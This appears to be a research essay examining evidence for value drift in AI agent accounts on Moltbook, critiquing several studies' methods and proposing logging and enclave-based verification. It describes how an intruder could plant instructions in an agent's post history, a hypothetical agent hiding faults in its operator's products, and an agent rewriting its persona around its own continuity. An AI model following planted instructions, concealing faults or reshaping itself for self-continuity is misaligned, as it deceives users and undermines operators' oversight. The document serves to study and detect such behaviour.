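If each of an agent's posts is equally likely to be its most popular, the average share of posts that come after the most popular one is 25% for an agent with two posts, 33% for three and 45% for ten. Popular agents will therefore have a higher share if they simply post more. The share can also exceed 50% without an agent ever posting faster, if its most popular post comes early. For example, an agent that posts once a day for 30 days and has its most popular post on day 12 makes 60% of its posts afterwards. Early successes were likely on Moltbook because posts had far fewer competitors in the first days.

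Feng and colleagues measured what they call identity drift by comparing each agent's profile description with the posts it wrote before and after its most popular post. For 71% of the agents, the later posts were less similar to the description. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

Feng and colleagues don't mention removing the mbc-20 commands from this comparison, though these made up 57% of all the posts they collected. The commands are lines of code, so they would resemble hardly any agent's profile. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts have a similarity of 0.345 to its profile and the commands have a similarity of 0.1. The average would fall to 0.256 if about 36% of its later posts were commands, even if its other posts didn't change. The researchers also paired profiles with other agents' posts and comments at random, and the typical similarity was 0.49, well above both averages.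 So the posts in the comparison probably included a lot of text that would not have matched any profile.

Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between an agent's profile and everything it had written so far also fell over time, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh, regardless of the votes it had received. This may be because agents describe themselves in their first posts and then move on to other things. Since later posts tend to match the profile less well, a decline after an agent's most popular post doesn't show that popularity caused it.

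*Good Question!* (2026) tested whether votes change behaviour by giving randomly chosen human users of the programming site Stack Overflow a single anonymous upvote on a question. Within four weeks, these users were 6.3% more likely than others to ask another question and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. The effect on answering lasted at least 12 weeks. Because the upvotes were random, neither the quality of the question nor the passage of time can explain the difference. Neither of the Moltbook studies assigned votes at random.

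The two findings are compatible, because an agent could post more after a success without imitating the successful post, and it could stray from its profile without moving towards what readers liked. The studies also cover different periods. Li and colleagues' data end the day before the flood of mbc-20 commands, and they had removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. Their result is the better supported of the two. It suggests that votes had little effect on what agents wrote about in the site's first 12 days, but it doesn't rule out slower effects. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) covers a longer period, with 3.1 million posts from Moltbook's communities over 100 days. It attributes the communities' distinct ways of writing to the agents they attract rather than to agents adapting after they join.

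### The model, operator and audience as one system

Ayrey's descriptions of his work suggest another view of drift, in which the whole arrangement of model, operator and audience drifts. Truth Terminal's posts depended on the model, on Ayrey's choices, and on messages the model read from followers and coin promoters, and it is hard to say which of these changed the account.

Such a system can drift steadily while its model stays the same. Suppose that 20% of Pincer's drafts mock careless users, and that this never changes. In March the operator publishes drafts unread, so 20% of the posts are mocking. Each mocking post gets three times as many upvotes as a non-mocking one, so mocking posts get 43% of March's upvotes. From April the operator reads five drafts for each post. If at least one is mocking, the operator publishes a mocking one with a probability equal to the mocking posts' share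 of the previous month's upvotes.

About 67% of the batches contain a mocking draft, and in April the operator chooses it in 43% of those batches, so about 29% of April's posts are mocking. Mocking posts then get a larger share of the upvotes, which leads the operator to choose them more often in May, and so on.

| | March | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
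| Mocking share of drafts | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mocking share of posts | 20% | 29% | 37% | 43% | 47% | 49% | 50% |

The share of posts levels off at about 51%. Nobody planned this, and the operator may believe that Pincer has developed a sharper sense of humour. A reader would see a gradual change over six months with no obvious edit.

Treating the system as a unit supports claims about the account as people encounter it. For example, Pincer's account, run by this operator for this audience, has become more cruel and will probably stay that way unless something changes. Someone deciding whether to follow it, or a site deciding whether to restrict it, can act on that without knowing which part of the system is responsible. The same applies to whole platforms. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports overall patterns of political propaganda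 without trying to identify the people behind the accounts. These patterns describe what Moltbook's readers see, regardless of who wrote it.

Claims about the model alone need other evidence. Pincer's model didn't change, so a developer who withdrew it because of the account's posts would be misplacing the blame. The posts also don't show that other accounts using the same model will become crueller, because their operators and readers may reward something else.

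The wider view also makes the word "autonomous" nearly useless. If the operator is part of the system that drifts, then the operator's edits are changes the system makes to itself, and almost any change is autonomous. Even xAI's changes to Grok's prompt after Musk's complaints would count as autonomous drift.

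## Who writes the posts on Moltbook, and which agents stay

Posts show drift in a system of model, operator and audience only if the same system produced both the earlier and the later ones. On Moltbook this is often doubtful. For part of the site's first week, strangers could write under any agent's name. Many early accounts soon stopped posting, while tens of thousands of new ones appeared.

### The open database

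At the end of January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is usually harmless because the database limits what its holder can see, but Moltbook's database had no such limits. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone with the key could read private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the secret codes agents use to log in. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent.

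Strangers could also rewrite posts that agents had already published. Moltbook blocked access to the tokens at 23:29 UTC on 31 January, but about an hour later Wiz could still replace the text of a live post, and the site didn't stop this until 00:44. It is not known how many people had used the flaw by then, so researchers studying the site's earliest posts can't be sure that the named agent wrote each one or that the wording is original.

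Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker who found the same flaw independently, explained in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* that an intruder could plant instructions in an agent's post history, and that the agent, which trusts its own earlier posts, would follow them when it next read that history. This matters for value drift because the agent's conduct could change even though its operator had edited nothing and its persona file was intact.

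Operators didn't need the flaw to post as their own agents, because they already had the tokens. They could send a short command to publish text that no model had written, and one programmer released a tool for this. On 25 February, Moltbook introduced puzzles to check that posters were AI. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts then rose by 160% and spam by 87%. The site relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so these figures don't show the effect of the puzzles alone, but the puzzles clearly didn't stop the spam.

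### How many people own the agents

Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the database, or one for every 88 registered agents, and concluded that Moltbook was largely people operating fleets of bots. That average is misleading because most of the agents were unverified. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that owners had verified just over 16,000 accounts, or about one per owner. Many of the other accounts may have been registrations that nobody completed, or the work of a few scripts, since the site let anyone create accounts without limit.

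Most registered agents never posted. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li collected posts and comments from 55,932 agents in the first two weeks and identified 18,651 owner accounts on X, or about three active agents per owner.

One person may have several owner accounts, however. Of the 18,651 accounts, 5,765 had no followers, and Li suggests that people created these specifically for Moltbook. There could therefore be far fewer people behind the posts than owner accounts.

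### Attempts to tell who wrote a post

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, traced the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to 9to5Mac, two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. A marketer could have typed either of the first two posts, told an agent to write it, or given an agent a persona that often brings up private messaging, and under any of these explanations the interest in secrecy came from the agent's owner.

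A post asking for a private channel could also appear without a marketer behind it. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, points out that language models learn from science fiction and from forums where people often ask to talk in private. A model is therefore likely to write such a request on a forum for bots.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the rest of the site's content. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), a paper on interpreting the activity of agents as users, treats Moltbook as a place where every poster is known to be an AI agent. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also treat the posts as communication between AI agents, and trace the posts' features to OpenClaw's files. But the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation on social media, examined about 47,000 posts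 from the first three days and judged their authorship "fundamentally ambiguous" (quoted in Li).

The institute's view is better supported for those three days, because the flaw was open for at least some of that time. Moltbook is a more reliable source for questions that don't depend on who wrote the posts, such as which posts attract replies. Authorship is essential for studying value drift. If an operator typed an account's posts in January and let the agent write them in February, the account's posts would change even though the agent had not.

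Fortune (2026) quotes Stewart as calling Moltbook's content a combination of human writing, AI writing and "some kind of middle thing". This seems more accurate than the claim that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", which Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes from Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that builds agents. Greyling's claim is true of setting up an agent, but it overstates how much people direct individual posts. An agent that replies to a stranger at four in the morning is following general instructions, and its operator may never read the reply.

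O'Reilly called the human share of posts "close to impossible to measure" in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, because the site receives only finished text through its programming interface. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* nevertheless estimates that people wrote two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. The estimate combines a language model's judgement of each post's style, weighted at 70%, with statistics such as variation in sentence length. Propensity Labs doesn't report testing the method on posts of known authorship, and it acknowledges that a person could have published text written by AI. An agent's post could also be mistaken for a person's, since an operator can tell an agent to write casually.

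### Li's timing method

Li tried to detect human involvement from the times of the posts instead of their style. The idea is that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular moments. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

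If Pincer posts exactly every 4 hours, its CoV is 0. If its gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the CoV is 1.3. An account that posts at random moments has a CoV of about 1.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

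These shares describe only 9,838 accounts. The other 82% had posted fewer than five times.

The method assumes that an agent left to itself posts regularly, but an agent can visit the site and decide not to post. Suppose that it posts with probability *p* at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

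CoV = √(1 − *p*).

An agent's CoV is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than 75% of its visits. An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of 0.71, which Li's method classes as unclear even if nobody interferes with the agent. The method therefore detects agents that post at nearly every opportunity but misses more selective ones.

Even the regular accounts don't fit the four-hour routine that Li describes. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, whereas a four-hour timer wakes an agent only six times. Two posts per visit wouldn't explain this, because very short gaps would alternate with gaps of nearly four hours and the CoV would be close to 1. These accounts probably used a faster timer, which could have been OpenClaw's default 30-minute heartbeat or a simple script that published a person's texts at fixed times.

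| How an account posts | CoV | Class under Li's method |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts at every four-hour visit | 0 | Autonomous |
| A script publishes a person's texts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent posts every four hours from 8:00 to 20:00, while its operator's laptop is on | 0.58 | Unclear |
| An agent posts on half of its visits | 0.71 | Unclear |
| An agent posts at every visit, but the site is down for 44 hours | 1.1, with 60 gaps | Human-influenced |

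Regular timing also doesn't show who wrote the persona. If an operator tells Pincer in its SOUL.md to preach the crustacean religion and then leaves it alone for two weeks, the timing of its posts is autonomous even though the preaching was the operator's idea.

Li compared the timing classes with other possible signs of human involvement and found almost no relation. Accounts with irregular timing were not significantly more likely to post promotional or forced-sounding content, and their owners' profiles on X didn't differ significantly either. Both relations had a strength of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li interprets this as evidence that timing and content capture separate kinds of human influence. That may be right, but the result would be the same if timing had little to do with human influence. Li later argues that the timing classes do predict which groups of similar posts an account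 contributes to, and presents this as independent confirmation of the method, but doesn't reconcile it with the earlier result.

Timing is stronger evidence when it links accounts to each other. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected up to 5 February, almost all on that last day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents are unlikely to do this on 877 posts, so a shared script is a good explanation. The four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a check for repeated text could have missed the connection.

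### The 44-hour shutdown

Moltbook went offline after the breach and restarted on 3 February. Li uses this shutdown as the main test of the timing method, but the shutdown also distorts the scores being tested. Li removed only gaps shorter than one second before calculating the CoV, so the shutdown still counts as a gap for every account that posted both before and after it.

Take an agent that posts every four hours without fail, apart from one gap of 44 hours. If it has *N* gaps in all, its average gap is 4 + 40/*N* hours and the standard deviation is 40√(*N* − 1)/*N* hours. Its score is therefore

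CoV = 10√(*N* − 1) / (*N* + 10).

With 60 gaps the result is 1.1. The score is above 1 for any *N* from 3 to 77, and a fortnight with a 44-hour break fits only about 74 gaps. Every agent that was active on both sides of the shutdown and otherwise posted exactly every four hours would therefore count as human-influenced. Only regular agents that stopped before the shutdown or started after it could count as autonomous.

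Li's figures for shorter periods fit this explanation. The share of accounts counted as autonomous was 47.9% from 3 to 6 February, after the restart, and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Shorter periods also leave less time for other irregular gaps, so the shutdown may not explain the whole difference.

The length of the shutdown is also uncertain. Li says it lasted from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Elsewhere in the paper, Li dates the start to 1 February, which would fit a length of 44 hours. Wiz's timeline supports the later start, since Wiz edited a live post in the first hour of 1 February. But Li's data also contain 101 comments from the four accounts with the common script on 2 February, when the site should have been closed under either start date. If the gap was 68 hours, the regular agent with 60 gaps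 would score 1.6.

According to Li, agents run by people returned first after the restart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% that the paper reports for all classified accounts and may come from an earlier version of the analysis. The comparison is also partly circular, because an account that posted before the shutdown and again soon after the restart has a long gap in its record, which alone can make its timing irregular. Accounts that joined later have no such gap, so the early returners could look more human-influenced even if no person prompted any of their posts.

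Li's explanation for the 47.9% after the restart contradicts another part of the paper. Li writes that agents on timers needed no manual set-up and resumed posting before the human operators did, but the paper also reports that the site had cancelled every agent's token. In that case, no agent could return until its operator installed a new token, and the order of return would depend mainly on how soon each operator noticed.

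Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to check the method against, and warns that errors may remain because the work was quick and relied heavily on AI tools. The 15.3% is best taken as the share of accounts with very regular timing. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of agents that ran by themselves.

### The origins of six viral themes

Li also searched for the first post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous and checked its author's timing class.

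| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Started by people |
| Crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Started by people |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Started by people |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Started by people |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
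| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The abstract states that four of the six themes came from accounts with irregular timing, but the results list only three, as did an earlier version that Complex quotes. The fourth is hostility to humans, which Li attributed to people because it fell so much after the restart.

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this would often happen by chance. Only four of the accounts that started themes had a timing classification. If 15.3% of accounts count as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts 51% of the time. At least three of the four would have irregular timing 39% of the time. The accounts that started themes also posted before the shutdown, so any that continued afterwards would have the long gap in their record.

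The first post to match a keyword may not be the origin of a theme. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers the post too sophisticated for an untrained system and more typical of careful human writing. But the agents run on trained models that write such essays easily, and Li doesn't describe any connection between this post and the later debates about whether agents are conscious.

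The decline after the restart is also weak evidence of human authorship. Li reasons that a theme shrank because the people who had promoted it had not yet reconnected their agents. But Li also reports that people's agents returned first, in which case themes that depended on people should have been especially common just after the restart. A change in which accounts were posting could explain the decline without either assumption.

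Some of these themes may well have begun with people. Li cites the absurd tone of the crustacean religion's founding post, with its 63 seats for prophets, as a sign of human creativity, but language models can also produce such jokes, whether or not anyone asks for them. Stewart's checks are better evidence of human origin for the posts he traced, because he identified particular owners with something to sell.

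People can also start a theme that agents then spread by themselves. In an experiment described by The Decoder, researchers set up several Moltbook accounts, automated their posts and upvoted them from their other accounts. Other agents soon began to publish variations of the content without instructions from the researchers. So knowing who started a theme isn't enough to tell who wrote most of the posts about it.

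### How turnover changes the average

A platform's posts can change because different agents are writing them. For example, a forum might have ten philosopher agents and ten mechanic agents, all posting equally often. Each philosopher devotes 40% of its posts to consciousness and each mechanic 4%, so the average is 22%. If eight philosophers leave and 12 mechanics join over the next month, the forum will have two philosophers and 22 mechanics, and the average will fall to 7%. To a reader, the agents would seem to have lost interest in consciousness, although none of them changed.

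This is the composition effect. To separate it from changes within agents, one can divide the accounts into those that stayed, those that left and those that joined. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the earlier and later averages for the agents that stayed, *L* the average for those that left, and *J* the average for those that joined. If the leavers wrote a share *l* of the earlier posts and the joiners a share *j* of the later ones, then

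change in the average = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + *l*(*S*₁ − *L*) + *j*(*J* − *S*₂).

In the example, the 12 agents that stayed average 10% both times, so changes within agents contribute nothing. The departures lower the average by 0.4 × 30 = 12 points and the arrivals lower it by 0.5 × 6 = 3 points, for a total fall of 15 points. *S* can also change if the agents that stayed post at different rates from before, even if none of them changes otherwise, so comparing each agent with itself is safer.

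Turnover on Moltbook was high enough that it could affect averages across accounts. Of the 629 accounts that Li classed as autonomous in the period up to 5 February, 474 (75%) published nothing in the next five days. In those same five days, 37,130 accounts posted for the first time, about two thirds of all the accounts in the two-week dataset. Some of the silent accounts may have returned later, but they contributed nothing to the averages for those days.

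Dube and colleagues found a similar pattern over 23 days. They counted 47,379 agents in the site's 100 largest communities, but the number active on a single day peaked at 12,029 on 31 January and then declined. The top 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments. The arrival or departure of a few hundred busy accounts could therefore change the site's averages more than a change in all the others.

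Turnover can also hide change. When Li extended the study from 10 to 14 days, the share of accounts classed as autonomous hardly changed overall. It fell by 4.7 percentage points because accounts whose timing had seemed regular turned out to be irregular, but new accounts with regular timing raised it by 4.6 points. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the average content of posts soon stabilised while individual posts still varied widely. A stable average doesn't show that the agents were stable, because agents can change in opposite directions or new ones can replace those that change.

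### The 43% fall in sentiment

*Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) reports a 43% fall in positive sentiment in Moltbook's first three days, a widely cited example of change on the site. Riegler and Gautam analysed 19,802 posts by 8,827 agents. Two programs scored each post's tone from −1 to 1, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

| Date | Average sentiment |
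|---|---|
| 28 January | 0.454 |
| 29 January | 0.340 |
| 30 January | 0.266 |
| 31 January | 0.257 |

The 43% is the fall in this average score, from 0.454 to 0.257, not a fall in the number of positive posts. Across the whole period, 66.6% of posts counted as positive and 14.3% as negative, and the average was still mildly positive on the last day.

Very different groups of agents posted on the first and last days, because the site's rapid growth began only on 30 January. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues) reports growth from 149 agents to 27,269 within nine days. The early scores are therefore based on a few hundred posts by the first arrivals, while the last is based almost entirely on posts by newcomers. If the newcomers were less enthusiastic from the start, the average would fall by this much without any agent becoming gloomier.

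Spam could have had the same effect. If 57% of posts had kept the original score of 0.454 and the other 43% had been neutral advertisements with a score of 0, the average would have been 0.26. This is only an illustration, since Riegler and Gautam don't report sentiment for spam separately. They did find cryptocurrency content in 19.3% of posts. Their explanation is that early enthusiasm gave way as spam and bad actors increased, which is mostly a composition effect.

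The average score also varied with the time of day. It was 0.494 for posts made around 19:00 UTC and 0.173 for those made around 21:00, a difference of 0.321, which is larger than the fall of 0.197 over the whole period. If the first day's posts came mainly from the more positive hours, part of the decline would only reflect the time of day the site opened.

Riegler and Gautam don't report how the same agents scored on 28 and 31 January, so their results don't show whether those agents became more negative. A later paper, *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, covers almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments and found little evidence that negative sentiment spread from one day to the next. Negative posts attracted more replies than others, but most of these replies were neutral.

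### Following the same accounts

Only comparing the same agents over time can show whether they changed, but most Moltbook accounts have too few posts for that. *Behind the Prompt* reports that about 80% of accounts posted five times or fewer in the first 12 days, and only 7% posted more than 20 times. Li and colleagues' test of how agents respond to votes therefore describes a small minority of very active accounts.

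Neither that test nor Feng and colleagues' comparison of posts with profiles clearly shows more than a slight change within agents, and both measured topics or wording rather than what agents favour. An agent's topics may also vary too much to provide a useful baseline. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li compared posts by the same author in 3,139 accounts and found almost no similarity between them, and no lasting topic or style. If this is right, a month in which Pincer writes about permissions instead of backups would be normal variation.

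Later papers have sometimes claimed more than this evidence shows. Wilson and colleagues appear to credit *The Moltbook Illusion* with finding that agents' behaviour depends mainly on SOUL.md and hardly responds to social feedback. That paper, by Li, doesn't test this. The idea of individual inertia comes from a separate paper by Li and colleagues, who didn't compare different persona files. Wilson and colleagues also cite the attack on Shambaugh as a documented case of personality drift after an agent edited its own SOUL.md, but it is still unknown who wrote the relevant lines.

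After inspecting OpenClaw's software, Dube and colleagues conclude that what looks like social learning is usually a short-lived response to the context, because agents lack a lasting social memory. But OpenClaw agents can save notes about other accounts, so the software doesn't rule out lasting change.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) repeatedly samples Moltbook's feed over two months and compares newer and older posts within each sample. This can show how the feed as a whole changes, but not whether a given agent changed, because each sample may contain different agents. Larger samples don't solve this problem if the accounts in them keep changing.

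*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes a cohort design, in which researchers choose a group of agents at the start and follow all of them. The design is modelled on medical research such as the Framingham Heart Study, which followed a defined group of people for years and recorded habits such as smoking before anyone knew who would fall ill. Researchers would likewise record what each agent does and encounters, and what happens later. They could also give every agent the same tasks, so that differences in their work aren't mistaken for differences in their behaviour.

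Following a fixed cohort of agents prevents newcomers from changing the average, but agents can still drop out. Suppose half the agents in a cohort become more combative and operators shut most of those down. A study of only the accounts that lasted six months would miss most of the drift. If operators instead kept combative accounts running because they attract attention, the study could overstate the drift. Researchers would need to record when and why each agent stopped posting, and compare the last posts of agents that left with posts from the same week by agents that stayed.

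An account that lasts may not keep the same agent either. Its operator can replace the model or the persona file, or sell the account, and a stranger with a copied token can post from it. Li writes that Moltbook replaced all tokens at the restart, but O'Reilly, when he spoke to Gizmodo, assumed that it had not replaced the exposed ones. If O'Reilly was right, anyone who had copied the database could have kept posting from those accounts after the site fixed the flaw.

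## Records and tests that could reveal drift in a public account

Operators have to start keeping records before an account's first post if they want to know whether the agent's values have drifted. By the time readers notice a shift, the software has usually discarded the rejected drafts, the feed has changed, and the agent may have overwritten its old files.

### What an operator would have to record

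| Record | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft, including rejected ones, and which of them appeared | That the operator's choices produced the shift, or that a person typed the posts | Why the drafts changed |
| Dated versions of prompts and persona files, with the author of each edit | That a person changed the instructions | Whether a person prompted the agent's own edits |
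| The exact model version and settings for each draft | That a new model or temperature produced the shift | Unannounced changes by the provider |
| Every change to the memory, with the old text | That the agent's notes changed, if there are no changes | Whether a changed note affected the agent's conduct |
| The full context of each draft | That the feed or the replies changed, if they stayed alike | Which part of a changed context mattered |

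The draft log has to include texts the operator abandoned halfway, such as the branches Ayrey didn't follow. With a complete log, anyone can calculate the share of drafts that touch on a theme, whereas the posts alone give only a range.

An operator could later delete embarrassing drafts, but a hash chain would reveal this. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and practically any change to the text changes the code. For each new record *r*ᵢ, the software calculates

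*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

so each hash depends on all the records before it. If the operator publishes the latest hash every day, anyone who later receives the full log can recalculate the chain and will get a different result if a draft is missing or reworded. The chain can't stop an operator from generating drafts on a second computer and logging only the good ones.

The history of the persona file should record the context in which the agent made each edit. Nobody has produced such a history for MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md, so the origin of its most combative lines is unknown.

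Together, these records let researchers rerun the agent as it was on a given date and change one thing at a time, if the old model is still available.

### TEE_HEE, an account that locked its makers out

An operator's records are only as trustworthy as the operator. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), a paper on proving where an agent's output came from, cites developers who impersonated their own agents for profit.

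In October 2024, a team from the AI company Nous Research and the crypto groups Teleport and Flashbots tried to make such impersonation impossible. They ran an agent called TEE_HEE in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't look into or alter. Nous Research gave Truth Terminal as an example of the problem, because nobody could check whether its operator was passing on the model's words faithfully.

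The program in the enclave took over an account on X as follows:

1. The developers gave the program the password of an email account.
2. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated itself.
3. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email account.
4. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, so that no one could get back in.
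5. It obtained a token for posting and then posted every 30 minutes.

The hardware also signed an attestation, a statement containing hashes of the software in the enclave and the name of the X account. The program requested the attestation just after changing the password, which tied the account to that software. The source code was public, so outsiders could check what the program did.

If the hardware and software worked as intended, no person could post from the account, edit the agent's memory or choose among its drafts. No one can establish nearly as much about Truth Terminal.

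The check had some gaps. Phala is the project behind Dstack, the software that ran TEE_HEE's enclave. Its guide, *truth of AI Agent*, explains that the measured configuration file also contained secret keys, so outsiders could not read the whole file. They could instead use a cryptographic proof that the file named the right program. The operating system was also not yet fully reproducible from its source code.

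The model ran outside the enclave. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to language models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it simply trusted OpenRouter to run the right model. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of ways to identify agents, also distinguishes proving which code an agent runs from proving which model produced a given text.

The attestation also didn't show that the agent's opinions were its own. People wrote the program and its instructions, and the enclave only kept them from being changed. An enclave could run a script that publishes a list of slogans, and its attestation would be equally valid. An agent with an attestation may therefore still follow a script that a person wrote before the enclave was sealed, although Nous Research used the term "sophisticated puppet" for any agent without one.

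The experiment didn't test whether TEE_HEE's values changed. The lock lasted only seven days, enough for 336 posts at one every half hour, and the team did not report asking the agent the same questions at the start and the end. But the design would suit such a test, because people were locked out of the program, the instructions and the memory, so a lasting change could come only from the model, what the agent read or its own notes.

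After the seven days, the program was due to print the passwords in a log so that the team could recover the account or hand it to another AI. After that, the attestation no longer guaranteed who was posting. The descriptions by Nous Research and Phala cover the launch and don't establish who has controlled the account since.

### Successors to TEE_HEE

Marvin Tong of Phala later built Spore.fun, where agents have their own cryptocurrency tokens. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, cites it as a live experiment in which agents evolve on blockchains secured by enclaves. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two "child" agents once the total value of its tokens reaches a threshold, which was 500,000 at the time, and the token holders vote on the children's characteristics. So people still shape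 the agents, even if no single operator can. Unsuccessful agents also die out, so the population can change from one generation to the next without any agent's values drifting.

Grigor and colleagues tried to make proof possible for agents that use a commercial model over the internet. In their system, a second party called the notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent's computer and the model provider. The notary can't read the exchange, but it signs a record of it, so the operator can't alter the model's reply afterwards. The agent's identity document lists the model (in one example, by a dated version name) and hashes of the code that prepares requests and reads replies.

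The demonstration used a trading agent rather than a social-media account. The proofs show that an output came from the declared configuration, but the operator can still choose which outputs to reveal, delay them, or present old ones as new. If an agent wrote five drafts for each post, every draft could carry a valid proof, and the operator could still publish only the mystical ones.

Proofs about what an agent read have a similar limit. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted computer can prove that data came from a particular website but not that the data are correct. An agent could prove that it had read a post on moltbook.com, but not that another agent had written the post.

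### Agents built for inspection

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that runs an agent for weeks or months and keeps enough information to reconstruct its decisions. The software normally only adds to the agent's ten memory stores. It changes a fact by adding an entry, and works out the current state by replaying the entries in order. A separate log records every model call, including the model's name, and every tool use. The software also saves dated versions of the whole folder.

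Springdrift shows why a list of edits to the files would not be enough. The software sends simple inputs to faster models and difficult ones to more capable models. If people began to ask easier questions, the faster models would write more of the answers, even though nobody had changed a setting.

Stored facts also lose influence with age. After *t* days, the software's confidence in a fact is

*c*ₜ = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/30)

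with the default settings, so a fact that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.2 after 60 days. When the text prepared for the model grows too long, the software also leaves out the least important parts. The agent may therefore stop acting on a fact that is still in its files.

Brady ran one Springdrift agent with one operator for 23 days, and it was in use on 19 of them. It communicated by email and a web page, not on social media. The deployment produced 494 entries about what had happened and 24,035 entries in the detailed log. The agent diagnosed faults in its own infrastructure and kept track of matters across email and the web, and the software recovered from 714 model timeouts without help.

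None of these results measures value drift, and measuring it was not one of the project's stated aims. The project had only one agent and no unchanged copy to compare it with, and Brady calls the evidence anecdotal. But the logs could support a later test if the redacted version that Brady promises to publish keeps enough of the agent's context.

In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers lengthened the time between an agent's wake-ups. The agent then named itself "sami" and rewrote its persona file, SOUL, around a greeting to the next self that would wake and read it. The dated log shows that the rewrite followed the researchers' change. Without the log, the agent would seem to have become preoccupied with survival spontaneously.

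The researchers interpret the episode as evidence that a threat to an agent's continuity can reorganise how it describes itself. Their reading is cautious, but one rewrite after one intervention doesn't establish the cause, because the agent might have rewritten the file anyway. They could have tested this by leaving the interval unchanged for some identical agents. They would also have needed to compare the agent's choices before and after, since those may not change when its self-description does.

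### Separating the memory from the feed

An operator with the right records can test whether an agent's memory or its feed caused a shift. Suppose readers notice in August that Pincer hides faults in its operator's backup tool more often than it did in February, and the operator has kept Pincer's first-day memory and feed.

Researchers make copies of Pincer that run outside the platform and save nothing. They ask each copy the same 50 questions about faults in the operator's products, some politely and some rudely, and count how often it hides a fault it knows about. They test all four combinations of first-day or current memory with first-day or current feed. "Memory" here includes any changes Pincer made to its own files. The model, its settings and the operator's instructions stay the same.

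The figures in this table are invented.

| Answers that hide a fault | First-day feed | Current feed |
|---|---|---|
| First-day memory | 10% | 38% |
| Current memory | 12% | 41% |

The total shift is 31 percentage points. To divide it, the researchers average the effect of each change over both versions of the other:

effect of memory = ((12 − 10) + (41 − 38)) / 2 = 2.5 points

effect of feed = ((38 − 10) + (41 − 12)) / 2 = 28.5 points.

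Changes in the feed Pincer reads account for 92% of the rise in how often it hides faults, so its situation has changed much more than its values. If the first-day Pincer and today's Pincer swapped feeds, they would also nearly swap how often they hide faults.

The averages can be misleading when the memory matters only in combination with the feed. Suppose Pincer hid faults 12% of the time with the new memory alone, 14% with the new feed alone, and 41% with both. With the old feed, it would seem almost unchanged. But among today's hostile posts, it would hide faults 41% of the time, compared with 14% for its first-day self reading the same posts. If that difference lasted, it would be value drift, so the researchers should publish all four figures along with the averages.

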